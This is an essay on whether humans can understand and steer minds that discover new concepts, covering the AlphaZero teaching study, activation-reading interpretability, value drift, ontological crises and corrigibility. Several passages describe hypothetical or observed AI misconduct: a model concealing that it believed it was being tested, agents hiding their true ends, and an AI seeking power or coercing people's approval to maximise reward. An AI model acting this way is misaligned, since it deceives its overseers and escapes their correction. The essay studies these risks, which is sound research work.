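In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess concepts that humans lack and teach them to some of the world's best players. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations, the numbers its network computes from a position. They looked for directions that consistently separated AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse lines from its search.

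The researchers then tested whether each concept could help an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in the relevant positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Many candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so that figure does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could represent them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

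Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
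| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves.

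In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but the grandmaster had not seen this use for them. The researchers admit that it is hard to say exactly what the examples of this concept have in common.

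The study is good evidence that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from examples, even when nobody can put them into words. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The grandmasters knew the rules and the goal, and they had spent their lives building a mental context for new chess ideas. AlphaZero also stayed the same while they studied it. A mind on a voyage of novelty would keep changing, and it might work on a subject that has no comparable human experts.

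### What people can read from models in 2026

Researchers can now read some of what language models leave unsaid. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

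The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but does not explicitly reward them for being faithful or understandable to humans. The copy that reads the description starts with the same background as the model that had the thought, so a few words about a novel concept might be enough for the copy and still mean little to a person. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the copy has a context for the twin that the person may lack.

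Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, much of what is inside these networks is less alien than many researchers feared. But an observer who knew what each neuron does still wouldn't know which groups of neurons are Doppelgängers, or what the neurons will contribute to after the model learns something new.

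Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey also sees more urgency in improving, evaluating and deploying tools that monitor a model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had described its own move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

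The need for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This trend fits Benson-Tilsen's prediction that observers will struggle to keep up, although these models may be thinking silently in familiar concepts.

### Knowing what a mind wants

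People can predict that Kasparov will win partly because they know he is trying to. Benson-Tilsen generalises this into the most important of his exceptions. Suppose an observer correctly understood that an agent fundamentally wanted some outcome X and nothing else. She would know that it would use anything it discovered to pursue X. This would tell her something about its ultimate effects, even if she couldn't predict any of its actions or explain any of its new concepts, and even if it kept finding new uses for every part of itself.

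If an observer knew for certain what a mind ultimately wanted, and that this would not change, she could predict the direction in which it would push the world without following its thoughts. Benson-Tilsen assumes this knowledge and does not say how anyone could get it. It would also have to remain true as the mind grew. Whatever makes an agent pursue a goal, such as its way of making decisions, greatly influences what the agent does to the world, so any process in the mind that steers towards some result has a reason to alter it.

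## Whether values can survive a change of concepts

Knowing what a mind wants helps people predict its effects only if the mind keeps wanting the same thing as its concepts change. In the second half of *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a mind that discovers a lot will probably become an agent, and that nobody yet has the ideas needed to specify what such an agent should want.

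### Why discovery brings agency

Benson-Tilsen uses "agent" to mean roughly a mind that pushes the world in some direction, and "values" to mean that direction. He thinks agency comes along with novelty "unannounced", so an AI's makers might get an agent when they wanted only a source of knowledge.

He offers several of his reasons only as suggestions. A mind that is to learn a lot has to investigate unfamiliar situations by itself, and "maybe" that kind of investigation is inseparable from agency. Looking for new things one could do might gradually turn into doing them. Some discoveries might also require an agent, or at least be easiest for one. His example is the idea of truth in general as a topic to investigate. An agent free to explore any domain would come across ideas that help with almost any goal, and people would want those ideas for the same reason. He asks what could find such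 ideas without being an agent, but doesn't answer.

He asserts other reasons with little argument. He writes that a mind that gains a lot of structure becomes strategically coherent, and that even a little strategic thinking can turn a mind that mostly understands things into one that optimises the world. He also holds that people can't separate the processes that make a mind's discoveries from those that make the discoveries usable, and that the processes that make the discoveries already involve some agency.

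His October 2022 essay gives a fuller argument, about search. Suppose people run a program to solve a problem they don't understand. The harder the problem, the more the program has to discover that wasn't in the problem statement. A program that discovers a lot is more likely to be able to keep discovering more, perhaps without limit, and Benson-Tilsen thinks any such program is a mind with agency. AlphaZero is a counterexample to any strict version of this argument, because it discovered a lot about chess without acquiring aims outside the game. The argument is more convincing for problems that span many fields.

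Agency isn't necessarily a problem, since an agent with one known and stable goal would be easier to predict than a mind with none. But goals are hard to observe, because agents with very different goals all have reasons to gather knowledge and resources, and so may behave alike for a long time. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could even hide whether a mind has ends of its own or is only serving people. His condition for a voyage that requires strong autonomy is that people know the mind's ends beforehand and know that they will stay stable, and this similarity in behavior makes that condition harder to meet. If people could keep correcting the mind along the way, they could start with less knowledge of its ends.

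### Drift or conflict

The October 2022 essay presents a dilemma that makes stable ends look hard to get. Its premise is that a mind's values depend on its concepts. A utility function assigns each possible world a number for how good it is, and a mind can only assign numbers to worlds it can conceive of.

When the mind fully integrates some new understanding, its concepts change, and so do the worlds it can conceive of. It may be able to translate its old values into the new concepts, but if there are several ways to do so, it will have to pick one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that its values have then shifted. This conclusion seems too strong for novelty in general, since learning the word "podcast" leaves most people's values unchanged. It is more plausible for diasystemic novelty, which changes many of the mind's concepts at once.

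The mind could instead keep the new understanding separate. But understanding only works inside a mind that connects it to other ideas and extends it to new cases. If the original agent, A, doesn't do this, another agency, B, has to. A then has to take B's advice without fully understanding it. A could check some of the advice by rediscovering it, as someone might rederive Kirchhoff's laws by experimenting with circuits, but this takes a lot of work and may leave some of B's choices unchecked. Benson-Tilsen therefore describes A and B as being in conflict. In his example, a programmer uses Solomonoff induction to find new ideas. The ideas it finds aren't part of her own mind, and they may amount to an agency that works against her.

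So an agent that wants a lot of new understanding must accept either a lot of drift or a lot of conflict. The weakest step in this argument is from separate agency to conflict. Benson-Tilsen observes that people get most of their understanding from other people, and a customer is rarely in conflict with her plumber. She can usually rely on him because their interests overlap and she can hire someone else. An AI's makers might have neither advantage, but showing that would take a separate argument. The dilemma also covers only the two extremes, complete integration and almost none, while most human learning probably lies in between.

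Benson-Tilsen says it isn't clear that integrated understanding has to change an agent's values, and asks why an agent couldn't use the new understanding while still judging everything in its old terms. He guesses that integration is desirable, that human values must somehow be compatible with it, and that alignment is mainly about integration rather than designing mechanisms to control a separate agency.

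### Translating a goal into new concepts

When an AI's concepts change, there can be more than one way to translate its values into the new concepts. In an invented example, an AI looks after a patient and has two concepts for his condition, awake, which it values at 1, and dead, which it values at 0. It then learns about a third condition, suspended, in which all the patient's bodily processes have stopped but he isn't dead. Its values could be translated so that suspended scores 1, because the patient isn't dead, or 0, because he isn't awake.

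The two translations agree on every case the AI could describe before, including every gamble between awake and dead. But suppose it must now choose between suspending the patient for certain and an operation that has a 50% chance of leaving him awake and otherwise kills him. Under both translations, the operation is worth $0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5$. Suspension is worth 1 under the first, so the AI suspends him, but 0 under the second, so it operates. If suspension is worth $s$, the AI prefers it whenever $s > 0.5$, and its old values don't determine $s$. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen says that an agent whose values are ambiguous has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and in doing so chooses its values.

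Stuart Armstrong, who calls his work on this problem "concept extrapolation", said in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several. The old idea of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. He warned that physics may mislead people here, because its concepts tend to have a single clear successor.

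When the AI learned about suspension, it faced a small ontological crisis. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) was an early attempt to resolve such crises. De Blanc imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new picture of the world may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. Its makers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which don't depend on its theory. De Blanc rejected this because people want the agent to change the world, and its observations are only a proxy for that.

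His method translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If a new state $x$ corresponds to an old state $i$ with probability $φ(i|x)$, then its utility is

$$U_{new}(x) = \sum_i φ(i|x)\, U_{old}(i).$$

To find these probabilities, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, we should get as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations after translation. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

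He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

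The result depends on the goal being at the end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. That answer is reasonable, but it comes from how the two corridors work, not from anything the agent's makers had said about the middle square. The same problem arises with the patient. The method would score suspension by how closely a suspended patient resembles an awake or a dead one for prediction, which may have little to do with why anyone wanted him awake. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

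### Acting only on clear cases

Benson-Tilsen's question about keeping the old terms suggests a more cautious policy. The agent would use its new understanding to find possible actions, but take one only if the consequences had an unambiguous meaning in its old concepts. It could still use new medicine on a dying patient if the patient would end up awake, but it couldn't use this policy to choose between suspension and the operation.

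Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a related idea, which is to learn simple concepts that stay close to the known examples. Suppose a learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule is "all odd numbers", which also admits −1 and $9^{999}$. A conservative learner might choose "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", which is still simple but excludes both. An AI could also plan conservatively by preferring familiar steps and flagging unfamiliar ones for a person to check.

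The drawback of conservatism is greatest for the kind of AI Benson-Tilsen has in mind, because people want it for its discoveries, and a conservative agent would hold back where those discoveries created possibilities that the old concepts didn't cover. Holding back doesn't always avoid the choice either, because a patient may die while the AI waits. If the AI flags unfamiliar steps, a person has to decide, and she may need to learn the new concepts first. Arbital adds that a powerful optimiser might search for loopholes in whatever counts as conservative.

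The AI's old concepts can also lead it to a clear but wrong verdict. Suppose it discovers that some patients who were unambiguously dead under its old concepts are actually suspended and could recover. If it sticks to those concepts, it will let them die.

### Values spread through a mind

All this treats a value as something like a list of scores that an agent could carry from one set of concepts to another. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen questions whether values are separate enough from the rest of a mind to be carried over this way. He conjectures that they are essentially diasystemic, meaning that a value consists of aspects of many other elements of the mind rather than being a separate element.

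Benson-Tilsen takes friendship as an example. A person notices her friend in the street more readily than she would notice an acquaintance, and noticing him can revive a friendship that had begun to fade. Some of her skills work better with him, so using them reminds her of him. These habits and memories support one another. Benson-Tilsen asks what would be left of the friendship if someone deleted everything in her mind that merely models the friend. She might feel a moment of warmth on seeing him, but it would probably fade.

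A person couldn't value blueberries without being able to refer to them, and she learned what they are by investigating the world with her hands. She could have used something other than hands, but she needed some way to investigate. If this is right, her hands, her trained eye for blueberries and her memory of where they grow do more than help her get them. An agent's way of finding and recognising things would then be part of what makes its values about those things, and new understanding can change how it finds and recognises them.

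The friendship example supports a claim about people as they are now. Benson-Tilsen allows that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values separate, and that even a person could write down that someone is a good friend and trust the note later. The blueberry example applies to more kinds of mind, but it shows only that a value depends on many elements. The value can stay the same when one of them changes, since someone who injures her hand still likes blueberries.

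He also gives a counterexample, the value people may place on parliamentary government. People who hold this value want a parliament to settle questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The value governs many things without being made of them, as a table supports the objects on it. It is a process value, which concerns how to make decisions. Benson-Tilsen calls it transsystemic because it points beyond the mind, as curiosity does. For example, a person's idea of ants is provisional, and her curiosity about ants leads her to investigate them and revise that idea.

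A process value doesn't need a score for "suspended" in advance, only a procedure for deciding what to do about suspended people. This seems to avoid the dilemma, but Benson-Tilsen argues that the procedure must itself be able to absorb new ways of thinking. If a parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, whoever does understand it can take power from the parliament and has no reason to give it back. Real parliaments rely on experts and the courts to regulate technology that few members understand, but this would be harder if the new technology were a way of thinking. Even to ban it, the parliament would need what he calls the "Understanding Police", who would have to understand it well enough to recognise it in disguise.

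This openness makes the value harder to predict. Benson-Tilsen notes that predicting which worlds a parliament would prefer might require simulating its proceedings in full. People could know that an AI would always follow a certain procedure without knowing where the procedure would lead, so they would not know the AI's ultimate ends in advance. Knowing the procedure might still be enough if people took part in it themselves.

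### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI would give people such a part. Benson-Tilsen describes corrigibility as a way for a mind to interpret itself. When the mind finds a plan that looks good, it considers why it has the plan and why the plan seems good. It regards itself as the product of people's flawed attempt to build a delegate, so its confidence in the plan might be one of the flaws. It treats its goals as stand-ins for a further goal it doesn't know, and it welcomes correction.

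Interpreting oneself can also create new values. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She already had the voice, but singing is now one of its purposes. Similarly, a corrigible mind would give all its existing goals a new role.

If people could build a corrigible mind, they wouldn't need to know all its ends beforehand, because they could keep correcting them. But corrigibility depends on concepts too. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen says he finds the idea compelling but that it relies on intuitions about words like "error" and "correct". A utility function, the best-known technical account of values, captures only some of what he wants from it. When a mind's idea of a flaw changes, its idea of what it should let people fix may change too.

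### Two other accounts of changing values

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how values might change without outside pressure. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of relativity. Utilitarians do this when they treat most moral intuitions as cases of promoting welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might then start lying whenever it seemed useful. Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into gaining power over the world.

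One commenter objected that a broader theory needn't disturb the values an agent already has. Someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute can learn what the whole machine does and still want that. Ngo replied that this person might learn from relativity that "minutes" and "spinning" depend on the observer's frame of reference, or have to decide what counts as the same gear once it has worn down. The commenter answered that these are cases of discovering that the old model was wrong, which differs from fitting a correct model into a larger one. The distinction is good, but it gives little reassurance about a mind on a voyage of novelty, because such a mind would constantly discover that its models were incomplete or wrong.

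In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make safe AI that learns somewhat as brains do, approached the problem through training. He imagines an AI with one learning process that updates its picture of the world and another that adjusts its desires to fit a reward signal. If the second runs for too long, the AI comes to want whatever earns a high reward, including cheating. For instance, if human approval is part of the reward, it might kidnap people's families to force their approval. Engineers could stop adjusting its desires early, perhaps after giving it a strong desire for "human flourishing". But they can't stop it learning about the world, and its concept of flourishing will change as it learns.

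Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because the concept seems to work so well for them. When a person asks whether some strange future would count as flourishing, she keeps consulting her own feelings about it. An AI that had only learned the concept would have no such feelings. Commenters replied that language models already judge unfamiliar cases quite well. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases may be more familiar than they look. Good judgement about imagined futures is still some evidence against him, but it can't establish how a model would handle concepts that no human has written about.

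Ngo and Byrnes agree with Benson-Tilsen that values depend on concepts, so learning can change what an agent wants. They differ over what might hold values steady. Ngo expects a pull towards simplicity to compete with what he calls conservatism, an agent's tendency to preserve its existing values. He thinks early AGIs may be more conservative than humans, and that developers could deliberately make them more so. Byrnes thinks holding a desire fixed isn't enough when the concept it refers to keeps changing. He considers two possible remedies, though he doesn't claim to have a plan for either. The first is to give the AI a desire so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous, but he knows of none that is also safe and useful. The second is to give it something like human social instincts, as a source of judgement it could return to.

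### Revising the concepts together

Benson-Tilsen thinks people first need better concepts of value, and that they can't improve these concepts one at a time. To explain corrigibility, for instance, a researcher needs to know what a flaw is. To explain that, she may need to know what an agent is trying to do, and then what trying is. Soon she is questioning all her concepts and has no settled ones to reason with.

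Benson-Tilsen proposes a "hermeneutic net" to get past this. Researchers would work through all the relevant concepts, developing each one enough to help with the others. For "action", they would collect clear examples, near misses and borderline cases, list the formal definitions and what each leaves out, and ask whether they could do without the concept altogether. They could then use this material when they turned to "decision", which might be defined as an agent's selecting an action. Whenever they improved a concept, they would restate the claims that use it. Benson-Tilsen calls the method untested and just the first obvious thing to try. He also recognizes that inventing concepts is of little use without a good way to reject bad ones.

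Others propose narrower projects. The essay *We are confused about agency* recommends identifying specific confusions that matter for AI safety, since agency takes many forms. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that many of the concepts on his list, such as probability, cause and information, already belong to established fields. They would take these as given, concentrate on confusing subjects such as agency and ethics, and test new theories on AI agents in simulated worlds. The commenter conceded that philosophical scrutiny might expose faults in the established theories, and that this might even be the key to alignment, but thought it unlikely.

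The example of the suspended patient mostly supports the commenter's view. The AI's difficulty was in working out what "awake" had meant and why it mattered, which it couldn't have learned from any established field. Its probabilities and expected utility arithmetic were fine, and revising them wouldn't have helped it choose.
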